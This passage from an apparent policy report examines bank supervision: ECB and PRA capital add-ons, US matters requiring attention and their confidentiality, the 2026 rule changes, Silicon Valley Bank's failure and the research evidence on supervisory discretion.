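of its risk-weighted assets in common equity, or about €10.6 billion. The average in the euro area is 11.2%. KBC (2025), a Belgian group, published a real example, without the guidance: 4.5% for the general minimum, 1.10% for Pillar 2, 2.5% for the conservation buffer and the rest for other buffers, making 10.85%.

### The ECB's new method

Before the 2026 review, ECB supervisors began with the bank's own assessment of its capital needs, chose an overall requirement and then tested whether it was reasonable. Under the new method, according to the consultancy KPMG's *Reforming add-ons*, supervisors choose an add-on for each risk from a range that depends on the bank's score for that risk. For a score of 2, the range is 0.10% to 0.25%. Supervisors then sum the add-ons and adjust the total.

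A bank that scored 2 on four risks would start with a requirement of between 0.40% and 1.00%. For the invented bank above, the top of that range is €600 million higher than the bottom, before any adjustment to the total. The ranges restrict supervisors only loosely. Deloitte's *Unpicking the ECB's new methodology for setting Pillar Two requirements* finds room for judgement at every step: the score, the add-on for each risk and the final adjustment. A separate unit inside the ECB checks the results for consistency. Deloitte suggests that supervisors may use the final adjustment for fast-changing risks that models based on past data capture badly.

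The change belongs to a larger overhaul. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) says the new add-ons should follow risk more closely and exclude risks that Pillar 1 already covers. Since July 2025, supervisors have followed up findings according to their severity, and can escalate to repeated fines if a bank doesn't fix a problem. Their decisions are shorter and reach banks earlier. They issued about 30% fewer new instructions in the 2025 review than the year before.

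None of this seems to have changed the totals much. The ECB described the requirements for 2027, the first set under the new method, as broadly stable.

### Britain

The PRA divides its add-ons in a similar way. "Pillar 2A" is the binding part and covers risks such as concentration, interest rates outside the trading book and shortfalls in the bank's staff pension scheme. The "PRA buffer" resembles the ECB's guidance. It draws on stress tests and can include an amount for weak governance until the bank improves it. The PRA publishes its methods for estimating each Pillar 2A risk but expects banks to keep the size of their PRA buffer confidential.

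The PRA is also revising its methods. PillarIQ's *PS15/26*, a summary of the policy the PRA finalised this year, says that credit risk drew the most comment from banks. The policy includes a new method for some retail lending commitments that a bank can cancel at any time, but the PRA exempted lending to small and medium-sized businesses. The PRA is using Pillar 2 to address these commitments, which resemble the 364-day credit lines that banks once used to avoid capital charges. It plans to consult on its other Pillar 2A methods in 2027, according to Reg Monitoring's *Live Updates*.

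### The American route

American agencies first tried to set capital requirements for individual banks without any specific power to do so. They treated thin capital as an unsafe or unsound practice and ordered the bank to raise more. The Fifth Circuit exposed the weakness of this approach in February 1983, in *First National Bank of Bellaire v. Comptroller of the Currency*. One part of the Comptroller's cease-and-desist order required the bank to reach a specified ratio of capital to assets. The court set that part aside because the record lacked substantial evidence that the bank's capital was inadequate.

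On that reasoning, an agency would have to prove in each case that the bank had too little capital. This is hard to do while the bank is solvent, because nobody can observe the correct amount and the bank can point out that it hasn't failed.

Congress intervened within the year. It was already working on a response to the debt crisis in Latin America, where American banks had lent heavily, and the Senate Banking Committee thought *Bellaire* had left the agencies' authority unclear. The International Lending Supervision Act of November 1983 (12 U.S.C. 3907) directs the agencies to make banks maintain adequate capital. It lets an agency set whatever minimum it considers necessary or appropriate "in light of the particular circumstances of the banking institution". The section does not limit this power to banks that lend abroad.

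If a bank falls below its minimum, the Act gives the agency two remedies. The agency may deem the shortfall an unsafe or unsound practice, which is grounds for a cease-and-desist order. It can also issue a capital directive, an order that may require the bank to submit and follow a plan for reaching the minimum. The agency can enforce the directive in court as if it were a final cease-and-desist order, without first holding the hearing that such an order requires. It may also consider the bank's progress when the bank asks permission to do something that would reduce its capital.

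Under its regulations, the OCC must give a bank written notice before setting an individual minimum capital requirement. The bank normally has 30 days to object, but the OCC decides. Courts have addressed how far they will review such decisions, and that review is one of the legal limits on supervisors.

American agencies set individual capital minimums for particular banks that worry them, whereas the ECB gives nearly every large bank a capital add-on. The closest American equivalent to the ECB's practice is the stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve uses stress tests to set this buffer for each of the largest banking groups, and it publishes each group's figure.

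*Bellaire* is a warning for anyone drafting a law on AI supervision. The Comptroller had one of the broadest standards in American law but could not enforce a capital requirement set for a single bank until Congress explicitly granted that power.

### Are the add-ons opaque and inconsistent?

ABN AMRO can see that its requirement is 0.9 percentage points higher than ING's. On €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that difference would be €900 million of capital. ABN AMRO knows what the ECB told it about its own mortgages, but it cannot see ING's letter or scores. So it cannot check whether supervisors would have treated the same weakness at ING the same way, and neither can investors or the public, who know even less.

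The ECB working paper *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements* (Oprica and Bobeică, 2026) provides some evidence on how consistently euro-area supervisors arrive at overall scores and Pillar 2 requirements. It finds that supervisors change the weight they give to parts of the score to reflect qualitative information, which smooths out swings in the result. Much of the judgement follows a common pattern across supervisors, but an important part is specific to the case.

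Critics and supervisors can both cite this finding in their favor. The specific part might reflect knowledge of the bank that no dataset contains, or only that some teams are stricter than others. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test such as giving the same bank's file to two teams that had not conferred.

Supervisors reply that add-ons differ because the banks themselves differ. The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) describes the review as a case-by-case assessment that uses a standardised method. The new ranges and internal checks should make unexplained differences rarer. Supervisors could also argue that banks would work around a fully published formula, as they did with credit lines.

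This answer is fair on inconsistency but weaker on opacity, because a supervisor can give reasons without publishing a formula. European authorities appear to accept this. According to banking.vision's *SREP 2.0*, the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes common guidelines for supervisors, has drafted guidelines under which supervisors would have to justify each Pillar 2 requirement for the specific bank and name the main risks behind it. The law firm PwC Legal, in *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations*, also sees the ECB moving towards judgements that it can explain and support with a legal basis. Both changes would mostly help the bank that receives the decision, because rivals and the public would still not see the reasons.

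Banks' requirements have moved closer together. For 2026, the common-equity part of the Pillar 2 requirement is between 1.1% and 1.4% for the middle half of banks, the narrowest range in recent years. Supervisors may have become more consistent, or banks more alike. Supervisory teams may also be settling on a conventional requirement of about 2% and departing from it only when they must, which would mean Pillar 2 is turning into a second general minimum. Outsiders would need to compare each bank's add-on with its scores to find out, but the ECB publishes the scores only as totals for groups of banks.

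## How do confidential findings change what a bank does?

American supervisors seldom need a cease-and-desist order to get a bank to fix something. They usually issue a confidential matter requiring attention (MRA). For more urgent problems, the Federal Reserve has the matter requiring immediate attention. The practice is older than the agencies' main enforcement powers. The OCC and FDIC quote 1951 instructions to examiners that call the comments on "Matters Requiring Attention" one of the most important sections of an examination report. Congress didn't create the cease-and-desist power until 1966.

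### One finding from start to finish

The bank that has never tested its backup payment system can serve as an example, with some invented details. In January, examiners ask for the bank's recovery plan, its records of past tests and the minutes of its technology committee. The bank has no test records. In March, they question the head of payments, who says that a test would take a weekend and nobody ever scheduled one. The bank can still change the outcome then, for example by showing that a contractor tested the backup last year.

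If it can't, the examiners draft a finding, their superiors review it, and the examiners present it to the bank's managers at a closing meeting. A written report follows. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a memo from the Fed's director and acting deputy director of supervision, tells staff how to write these findings. It says that the criticisms in the report should not differ materially from those at the closing meeting, and that each MRA should be specific enough for a typical bank employee to recognise the deficiency and know what fixing it would look like. An instruction to run a full test of the backup every year would meet this standard, but an instruction to improve payment resilience would be too vague.

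The bank's managers reply with a plan that names the person responsible and sets a deadline. Over the summer the bank tests the backup, finds two faults and repairs them. Its internal auditors, who report to the board rather than to the managers they check, then confirm that the work is finished, a step called validation.

Examiners used to repeat the internal auditors' validation of a fix, and often kept the finding open to see whether the fix lasted. Guynn and Williams told Fed examiners to stop both practices. Examiners must now rely on the auditors' work unless the bank has no internal auditors, or they are ineffective or haven't validated the fix. Examiners must close the finding as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, and issue a new one if the fix fails later. This saves time, but it puts a lot of trust in auditors who may have let the bank go for years without a test.

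The old process was slow. *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026), a report by the Fed's inspector general, covers findings at large and foreign banks. The sampled findings all came from reviews of one topic across several banks. For most of them, staff took several months to finish validation after the bank submitted its evidence. The Fed's guidance set no deadline for validation. A count of open findings therefore partly measures the supervisors' backlog.

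If the bank ignores the MRA, examiners can lower its rating, most obviously the management grade. They can also ask the directors to sign an informal agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding, which lists the corrections they promise to make. The agencies don't publish these agreements, and courts don't enforce them. A formal written agreement or a cease-and-desist order is normally public, and the agency can fine a bank that violates one. Examiners don't have to take these steps in sequence, and a serious weakness can lead directly to a cease-and-desist order.

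### Why banks comply

The legal force of a matter requiring attention (MRA) is unclear. One commenter asked the OCC and FDIC to confirm that an MRA is a warning of possible enforcement and not a binding order. The agencies agreed that failing to address an MRA is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, but maintained that a bank "must take corrective action". They trace their authority to "visitorial powers", an old legal term for the right to inspect a bank's affairs. A right to inspect doesn't obviously include a right to demand corrections, and some critics regard MRAs as rules made without the required procedure.

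Few banks find it worthwhile to test the point, because an open MRA is evidence for a lower rating, which brings restrictions and higher insurance premiums. A financial conglomerate has more to lose. Tarullo notes that since the 2007–09 crisis, Congress has required both the holding company and its banks to be "well managed" for the group to combine commercial and investment banking. A group that loses this status has to agree on corrections with the Fed and faces limits on expansion until it makes them.

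The Fed recently made it easier for large banking groups to keep their "well managed" status. Under revised ratings in force since 16 January 2026, one deficient component out of three no longer disqualifies a group unless the deficiency is severe. About 80% of banks with more than $100 billion of assets now count as well managed, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* attributes the increase in January to the new definition. The banks themselves are unlikely to have changed much in a month, but many now have less to fear from an adverse finding about, for example, their internal controls.

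Banks also need permission to merge or open branches. The agencies can refuse a merger because of doubts about the bank's "managerial resources" or the effect on financial stability, and an unresolved MRA may suggest poor management. Suppose the bank in the example has agreed to buy a rival and would lose $20 million if the deal failed. Testing and repairing the backup would take 1,000 hours of consultants' time, which would cost between $300,000 and $1.2 million at the $300 to $1,200 an hour that the OCC quotes for top firms. Even if the managers think the finding is silly and see only a 10% chance that it would block the merger, the expected loss from resisting is $2 million, so they will pay for the test.

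The threat of a formal order matters even when the agency would struggle to obtain one, because the agency can use examination reports as evidence in a later case, and customers and investors would learn from a public order that something is wrong. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress also made it easier for agencies to turn advice into enforceable orders. It told them to set standards for matters such as internal controls and loan documentation, either by regulation or by guideline. An agency can demand a corrective plan from a bank that fails to meet a standard, even if the standard is only a guideline. If the bank doesn't submit an acceptable plan or follow it, the agency can issue an enforceable order.

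Finally, a bank deals with the same agency, and often the same examiners, for years. It can appeal a finding, but the examiners it says were wrong may grade its management at the next examination. Managers who dispute a small point also use up goodwill they may need for a large one.

This pressure can make banks too cautious. The FDIC concedes that negative feedback from examiners may discourage banks from offering some lawful products and services, though it has no data on how often this happens. The legal consequences of a low rating are easy to look up, but it is much harder to find out how often banks give in to demands they consider wrong, because neither side is allowed to publish their correspondence.

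### What a bank may not reveal

Examination reports, ratings, MRAs and related letters are confidential supervisory information. The agencies treat them as their own property, even when they are in the bank's files. A bank can share them with its directors and staff and, under certain conditions, with its lawyers and auditors. The bank may not show them to investors, journalists or other banks without permission, and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. The Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports, so the public can't obtain them by request.

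The secrecy covers what the examiners think, but not the facts about the bank's own business. The bank in the example could announce that it had never tested its backup, and might have to if the weakness mattered enough to investors. It could not say that an examiner had criticised it for this.

In lawsuits, the agencies can also rely on the bank examination privilege. Shareholders who accuse a bank of hiding bad loans, for example, may want to know what examiners told its managers. The privilege belongs to the agency, so the bank can't waive it. The D.C. Circuit explained in a 1992 case about subpoenas to the Comptroller and the Fed that the privilege protects examiners' opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. A judge can override it if the need for the evidence outweighs the harm of disclosure. The court reasoned that supervision depends on a continuing exchange of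 criticism and response, and that people will be less frank if they expect opposing lawyers to read it.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is fairly persuasive for a live examination. A bank's head of payments is more likely to admit that nobody tested the backup if the admission won't be made public. Secrecy may also prevent runs. Depositors who read that a regulator had found a flaw in the bank's payment system could not easily tell whether it was quick to fix or threatened the bank's survival. Those with more than the insured $250,000 would have good reason to move their money before finding out.

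But both arguments weaken with time. Few depositors would withdraw their money over a problem the bank fixed six years ago. Congress also requires agencies to publish final orders, which generally concern more serious problems than MRAs do, but lets an agency delay publication if publishing would seriously threaten the bank. The agencies could similarly publish old MRAs, or recent ones with the names removed, although a large bank might be easy to identify.

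Critics point out that secrecy prevents findings from becoming precedents. As with the ECB's capital add-ons, a bank can't see whether its rivals got the same treatment. The Fed has moved slightly towards disclosure. When its examiners review one topic across several banks, they are now supposed to give those banks the results in confidence, including comparisons between the banks.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the supervisors. The main exception comes after a bank fails, when the agency may publish its letters to the bank, as the Fed did for Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. So the public sees cases in which supervision did not save the bank, but almost none in which an examiner's private warning did.

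### The 2026 standard for MRAs

The OCC and FDIC's rule, which narrowed the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice from November 2026, also limits when examiners can issue an MRA. They can issue one if the bank has broken a banking or banking-related law, or if its imprudent conduct "could reasonably be expected to" cause material harm to the bank or risk of loss to the insurance fund under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. The test for an unsafe practice is the same as this second test, except that the harm or risk must be "likely".

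The agencies add that "reasonably foreseeable" conditions need not be the most probable ones. For example, they say that during 2022 examiners could have considered a steep rise in interest rates foreseeable and issued an MRA to a bank that such a rise would badly hurt. The agencies believe that the standard could have dealt with the risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank. But examiners can't base an MRA on "speculative concerns", and these are easier to tell apart from foreseeable risks in hindsight. In early 2022 a bank could have found plenty of forecasters who expected rates to rise only modestly.

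The untested backup shows how much depends on what counts as a condition. On the earlier invented figures, the main system has a 2% chance of serious failure each year, and the overall chance of material harm is 0.5%. An examiner could argue, though, that every payment system fails eventually and that a failure is therefore a reasonably foreseeable condition. Given such a failure, the chance that the backup also fails and the outage lasts long enough to do material harm is

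50% × 50% = 25%.

The bank would answer that a 2% event is speculative and the right figure is 0.5%. The rule doesn't determine who is correct, and examiners don't have to quantify the risk to issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) or to cite an unsafe practice.

The agencies plan to issue MRAs for violations of law only when the violations are "substantive", meaning that they are systemic or form a pattern, have more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, records or customers, require more than minimal repayments to customers, or involve insider misconduct. Examiners can order a bank to correct smaller violations without an MRA. An imminent violation doesn't qualify, and neither does a failure to follow the agencies' own safety-and-soundness guidelines. An examiner who relies on a guideline must also show that the conduct threatens material financial harm.

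### Advice that a bank may ignore

If the examiner loses the argument about the backup, the finding becomes a non-binding "supervisory observation". The bank doesn't have to write a plan or show the observation to its board, and examiners aren't allowed to track whether the bank follows the advice. They also can't turn an observation into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it at several examinations in a row, unless something about the bank or its environment has changed enough to meet the MRA standard.

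One commenter wanted examiners to be able to escalate advice that a bank repeatedly rejects. The agencies refused, saying that banks should use their own judgment about improvements that no MRA or order requires. This is consistent with the rest of the rule, but it means examiners can do little about a weakness that poses a serious but unlikely harm, even if it persists for ten years.

Examiners may still use the information behind an observation to support a bank's rating. In their 2025 proposal, the agencies suggested pairing every downgrade to a composite rating of 3 or worse with an MRA or an enforcement action, but they dropped the idea from the final rule as outside its scope. So a bank is free to ignore the advice about its backup, but a cautious one will probably run the test anyway, because skipping it could contribute to a lower rating, with the usual consequences for its premiums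 and merger plans.

### The Federal Reserve's parallel changes

The Fed has moved in the same direction as the OCC and FDIC through instructions to its staff, which it first issued in October 2025. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said in a Federal Reserve (2025) press release that the aim was to sharpen supervisors' focus, not to narrow it. The April 2026 memo by Guynn and Williams replaced those instructions.

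Under the memo, Fed examiners may base an MRA on a threat to a bank's safety only if a deficiency has caused significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm". They must estimate the harm's probability and severity with whatever tools they have, and need enough evidence to make the estimate plausible. Guynn and Williams give two examples of significant harm: a loss that leaves the bank less than "well capitalized", the top regulatory category, and a significant outflow of cash within a short time. A payment failure could cause such an outflow, but an examiner would struggle to call a 0.5% chance significant. The OCC might therefore issue an MRA for the same untested backup, while the Fed might issue only an observation.

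For an enforcement action, the memo requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm". It defines abnormal as "substantially higher than normal or significant". The definition could mean that the risk must be well above significant, or that a significant risk is enough. On the second reading, an enforcement action would require no more risk than an MRA does. The vice chair can grant exceptions to both standards where the law allows.

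The Fed has also brought back observations. According to RegAlert's *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*, it abolished them in 2013 so that banks would concentrate on MRAs. It now hopes restoring them will help examiners concentrate on material risks. If a bank discovers a deficiency itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally treat it as an observation even if it would otherwise merit an MRA. This gives banks a good reason to look for their own weaknesses and report them, which secrecy alone can't do.

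The memo shifts some leverage from examiners to banks. It encourages banks to tell senior officials when examiners depart from the new principles. Fed examiners must also rely as much as possible on the work of a bank's main supervisor, and reviews across several of the largest banks now need a senior official's approval. Tarullo cites a press report that the Fed plans to cut its supervision staff by 30%. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports that Bowman announced a reorganisation of supervision in October 2026 into five regions, each under one leader.

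All this rests on a memo, so a future vice chair could reverse it much faster than the OCC and FDIC could repeal a regulation. Banks can't count on the memo's protections lasting, and examiners know their instructions may change again.

### How many findings, and about what?

The Fed publishes counts of open findings without naming banks. At the end of 2025, the groups below had 1,618 open MRAs and matters requiring immediate attention.

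| Group | Institutions | Open findings | Average per institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| US groups of global systemic importance | 8 | 121 | 15.1 |
| Other US groups with $100 billion or more | 16 | 162 | 10.1 |
| Foreign groups with $100 billion or more in the US | 17 | 174 | 10.2 |
| US groups with $10 billion to $100 billion | 98 | 154 | 1.6 |
| US groups with less than $10 billion | 3,316 | 1,007 | 0.3 |

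Large groups have more to examine and more examiners. The average number of findings for small groups is also misleadingly low, because the Fed often supervises only the holding company, while the OCC or FDIC examines the bank and issues its own findings.

Among US groups with less than $100 billion, the largest category of findings was information technology and operational risk, which includes cyber risk, followed by risk management and internal controls. For foreign groups of that size, it was compliance with money-laundering and sanctions rules. Many technology and control findings concern failures that may never happen, so they are among the hardest to justify under a standard based on probable financial harm.

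Open findings at the smaller US groups fell markedly in 2025, to about their level before the 2023 bank failures. In February 2026 the Fed began checking every remaining safety-and-soundness finding against its new principles, and closed some or downgraded them to observations. Bowman (2026) told Congress in June that many of the findings had cited faults in procedures or documents rather than threats to safety, and that others had held banks to the best practices of much larger banks. In a July speech, *Modernizing financial regulation*, Bowman pointed out that Silicon Valley Bank had dozens of open findings when it failed, and concluded that more findings don't make supervision better. That is true, but the same fact could mean that supervisors should have escalated the serious findings sooner.

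The review was always likely to produce this result because, under the new principles, examiners should give procedural faults low priority. The result doesn't show whether the discarded findings were trivial, and outsiders can't check because the findings are confidential.

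## Does supervisory discretion catch risks that rules miss?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) is the best-documented recent test of supervisory discretion, and the supervisors did badly. The bank met its capital requirements as it headed for collapse, which is the kind of case supervision is meant to handle. Examiners found many of its weaknesses but did not get it to fix them in time. Studies of larger groups of banks are more favorable to supervisors, but they don't separate the effect of discretion from that of enforcing rules.

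### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

SVB's customers were mainly technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. Venture funding boomed during the pandemic, and the start-ups deposited the money. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured. Tarullo puts the figure for the whole industry at about 45%.

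SVB invested much of this money in US Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. These carry almost no risk of default, but many paid a fixed rate for years, so their market price fell when interest rates rose. The securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, which means that a rise of one percentage point in market rates would cut their value by roughly 6.2%. On $100 billion of such bonds, a rise of 2.5 points would cost about

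$100 billion × 6.2% × 2.5 = $15.5 billion.

The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. SVB classified most of its bonds as "held to maturity", an accounting category for bonds that a bank intends to keep until the borrower repays them. The unrealised loss on these bonds grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion during 2022, when the bank's entire equity was $15.5 billion. But a bank doesn't deduct such losses from its capital unless it sells the bonds, so SVB's capital ratios stayed well above the minimum.

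The bank's managers made things worse in 2022 by removing their hedges against rising rates because they expected rates to fall. The bank's long-term interest-rate risk, as measured by its own model, had exceeded internal limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the managers also changed the model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the reported risk even though the change did not alter the bank's bonds or deposits.

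The managers did much the same with liquidity. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its review of the failure, describes the bank's internal stress test, which estimated whether the bank had enough ready cash to survive a wave of withdrawals. In August 2022 the test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. In October the managers adopted milder assumptions about lending commitments and payments during the day, which reduced the cash required by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively.

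On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of its deposits, and had requested another $100 billion for the following morning. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days in 2008, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. California's banking regulator closed SVB on 10 March. By May the FDIC estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

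### What supervisors missed

A Federal Reserve team for regional banks supervised SVB until 2021 and gave its liquidity a 1, the best grade, in three successive examinations. The examiners took comfort in the bank's large stock of bonds, which it could sell if it needed cash. They also relied on a standard measure of "core" deposits that excludes large fixed-term deposits and money raised through brokers. The measure counted SVB's huge uninsured balances as stable, although customers could withdraw them at any time.

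The examiners had little time to look further. For 2019, a statistical model recommended 4,870 hours of work on SVB, including 3,920 for credit risk and only 50, about 1%, for liquidity, the risk that later caused the bank to fail. The team spent more time than the model recommended, but its hours fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, while the bank's assets passed $100 billion. Officials told the inspector general that the model was designed for community banks, and one called its recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff". Early in the pandemic, the Fed classed SVB as low risk because its customers were not hotels or restaurants, and cancelled five examinations.

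A larger and more experienced team took over SVB's supervision in 2021, but it concentrated on how the bank managed risk and paid less attention to its financial condition. In June 2022 the Fed's own surveillance staff listed SVB among the banks with the highest unrealised losses. Two months later, the examiners wrote to SVB that its large holdings of cash and government-backed securities mitigated some of the risks of its rapid growth.

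Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute drew a lesson from this that suits banks. He argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had issued findings without setting priorities or focusing on the financial risks that caused SVB to fail. The inspector general's account of the second team supports this. But the first team concentrated on financial results, and it gave SVB top marks for liquidity and a satisfactory grade for management while noting repeated weaknesses in its controls. An instruction to focus on material financial risk, like the one the agencies began giving examiners in 2025, would have helped only if examiners had recognised which risk was material.

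### What they saw but did not press

The Fed issued 54 supervisory findings to SVB from 2019 onwards, and Federal Reserve records show 31 still open at the end of 2022. That was about three times the number at similar banks. The main events were these:

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Deposits were concentrated and could leave quickly | Issued a matter requiring attention (MRA); kept the liquidity grade at 1 |
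| February 2021 | Technology controls were poor | Issued three urgent findings; planned an informal agreement, then dropped it |
| November 2021 | Liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plans were inadequate | Issued six findings; postponed new ratings |
| May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three urgent findings |
| July 2022 | The bank lacked the 30-day liquidity buffer required by regulation | Issued no finding |
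| August 2022 | The earlier weaknesses remained | Cut the management and composite grades to 3, and liquidity to 2 |
| November 2022 | The interest-rate model was unreliable | Issued an MRA; scheduled a full review for May 2023 |
| February 2023 | Unrealised losses had reached 110% of capital | Briefed the Fed's Board of Governors |

The second team was already considering downgrades in late 2021. It hesitated because its predecessors had rated SVB satisfactory only months before, and senior staff wanted more evidence. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had formal authority to change the ratings but in practice sought agreement from Washington. After the August 2022 downgrade, supervisors planned an informal agreement with SVB covering its main weaknesses. They spent more than seven months preparing it, and SVB failed before they delivered it. As late as January 2023, supervisors thought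 the liquidity rating might go up or down, depending on withdrawals, according to meeting notes described in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

Policy also played a part. Staff told the Federal Reserve reviewers that they had felt pressure in the preceding years to reduce burdens on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required this. In 2021, staff dropped the planned agreement on technology because they thought the Fed's leaders would not pursue it.

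The July 2022 entry in the table is the hardest for defenders of discretion to explain, because a rule exposed a problem that supervisors then excused. SVB had just become subject to a rule requiring enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of projected outflows, and it fell short. Its managers called the shortfall "operational", meaning that the bank owned plenty of bonds but had not arranged ways to turn them into cash quickly. Supervisors accepted this explanation. The Fed's reviewers later concluded that the bank had apparently broken the rule and that supervisors should have issued an urgent finding.

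The reviewers knew the outcome, which makes every delay look worse. One person told the inspector general that the team had proposed an in-depth interest-rate review but put other serious problems first. That choice was probably defensible at the time. The reviews also contain little about the informal discussions in which supervisors make many of their decisions, so outsiders often can't tell whether an examiner raised the right concern and a superior overruled it.

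Reviews of Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which failed the same spring as SVB, also found that supervisors were slow to act. In 2011 the Fed's inspector general examined 35 bank failures from 2009 to 2011 and found that many examiners had identified the key risks but had not forced the banks to deal with them in time. The Fed acknowledged this finding in its SVB review.

### Evidence from many banks

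Reviews of failed banks leave out the banks that examiners rescued. Comparing closely supervised banks with others can also mislead, since supervisors spend the most time on weak banks. Suppose close supervision halves a weak bank's chance of failure from 10% to 5%, while sound banks, which examiners mostly leave alone, fail 1% of the time. The closely supervised banks would still fail five times as often as the sound ones, and a careless researcher might conclude that supervision is harmful.

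One solution is to find an event that changed supervision for reasons unrelated to the banks' health. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) used a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. Tarullo cites the paper as evidence that on-site examination makes supervision more effective. Other studies look at different outcomes. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser's *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) is about bank performance, and Granja and Leuz's *The Death of a Regulator* (2024) is about how strict supervision affects lending and business activity.

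Most researchers in this field have ties to a banking agency, which gives them access to confidential ratings. Their conclusions vary, partly because they ask different questions. Tarullo thinks the research as a whole suggests that supervision has made banks safer. This is a good reason to have examiners but a weaker argument for giving them wide discretion, because examiners inside a bank both enforce rules and use their judgment. Comparing more examination with less doesn't show whether the enforcement or the judgment helped.

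Tarullo also doubts that it is enough for supervision to make the typical bank somewhat safer, because supervisors might still miss the rare bank that complies with the rules while building up a dangerous position. Three of the 30 largest US banks failed within two months in 2023, although First Republic might have survived if the other two failures had not frightened its depositors.

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae, Curti and Gerlach, 2026) uses confidential supervisory data and concludes, in a passage that Tarullo quotes, that examiners become "more conservative following periods of stress and more permissive during expansion". Banks often make their worst loans during an expansion, so examiners may be most lenient when they are most needed. Legislators also relax rules in good times, but they have to do it in public, as Congress did for mid-sized banks in 2018.

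### Why the failures recur

The supervisory lapses of 2023 developed over several years, under agency leaders appointed by presidents of both parties. Tarullo therefore looks for causes that would remain even under leaders who favoured tough supervision.

One problem is that Congress has told supervisors to keep banks safe and sound without saying what chance of failure is acceptable. After a failure, almost anyone can therefore say that supervisors should have done more. This may be why politicians, banks and the agencies themselves could all blame supervision for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse without agreeing on what to change.

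Expertise is also scarce. The five largest US banking groups had combined assets of about $2.3 trillion in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than a threefold increase after inflation. Their trading assets grew from about $340 billion to $2.1 trillion. Over the same period, the number of OCC examiners rose by about 27%. Examining one large bank takes less work than examining several small ones with the same total assets, but complex trading positions are much harder to assess than loans. The FDIC partly blamed its poor oversight of Signature on trouble filling posts and on staff who lacked the right skills.

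Political pressure mostly pushes bank supervisors toward leniency. In many industries, some people have a direct interest in strict regulation, such as workers who want safe factories or people living beside a river who want clean water. Few people want their bank to lend less during a boom. In January 2006 the agencies tried to act early by proposing guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Banks objected, and at a hearing that September members of Congress from both parties complained that the guidance would hurt economic growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after heavy losses on commercial property, though the episode doesn't show how many of them firmer guidance would have saved. Timothy Long, then the OCC's chief bank examiner, said in 2009 that it was hard to tell people to stop lending at the height of a boom.

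Secrecy adds to the imbalance. A bank that thinks its examiner is too harsh can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress, but the public usually learns that an examiner was too lenient only when the bank fails. Agency leaders can also relax supervision quietly, for example by asking for more proof before an enforcement action, whereas changing a regulation would require public notice and comment.

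Tarullo's least obvious explanation is that leaders who want rigorous supervision can end up discouraging judgment. They can't watch every examiner, so they set priorities, such as reviewing how banks manage a fast-growing type of loan. Over time the priorities become a checklist. Examiners who complete it can say they did what the agency asked if something else goes wrong. If they skip an item to investigate an unusual risk at a particular bank, they may be reprimanded, or their superiors may reject the resulting case. A longer checklist also leaves examiners less time to look into other risks.

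Tarullo has asked many supervisors about these incentives. They generally answered that a bank's failure is unlikely and far off, while departing from the leaders' priorities would hurt their careers immediately. Tarullo admits that this evidence is unscientific, but the supervisors' answer would explain how examiners can bother banks with minor findings, to show that they have covered the list, and still miss a fatal weakness.

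Tarullo expects modest reforms to help only a little. He thinks artificial intelligence may eventually be the best way to make up for supervisors' limited expertise and to monitor their work.

### Forbearance and capture

An older explanation is that supervisors have personal reasons to delay. Edward Kane developed it after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when officials let insolvent lenders stay open while their losses mounted, a practice known as forbearance. Kane argued that closing a lender would have exposed the supervisors' own failure, so they preferred to wait until they had moved on to better-paid jobs.

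Delay is expensive because the owners of an insolvent lender have little left to lose. Suppose a lender owes its insured depositors $5 million more than its assets are worth. Closing it today would cost the insurance fund $5 million. If it stays open, its owners might take a gamble with a 25% chance of gaining $10 million and a 75% chance of losing $10 million. A win would make the lender solvent again, but a loss would leave the fund to cover $15 million. The fund's expected cost would be

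75% × $15 million = $11.25 million,

more than twice the cost of closing the lender immediately.

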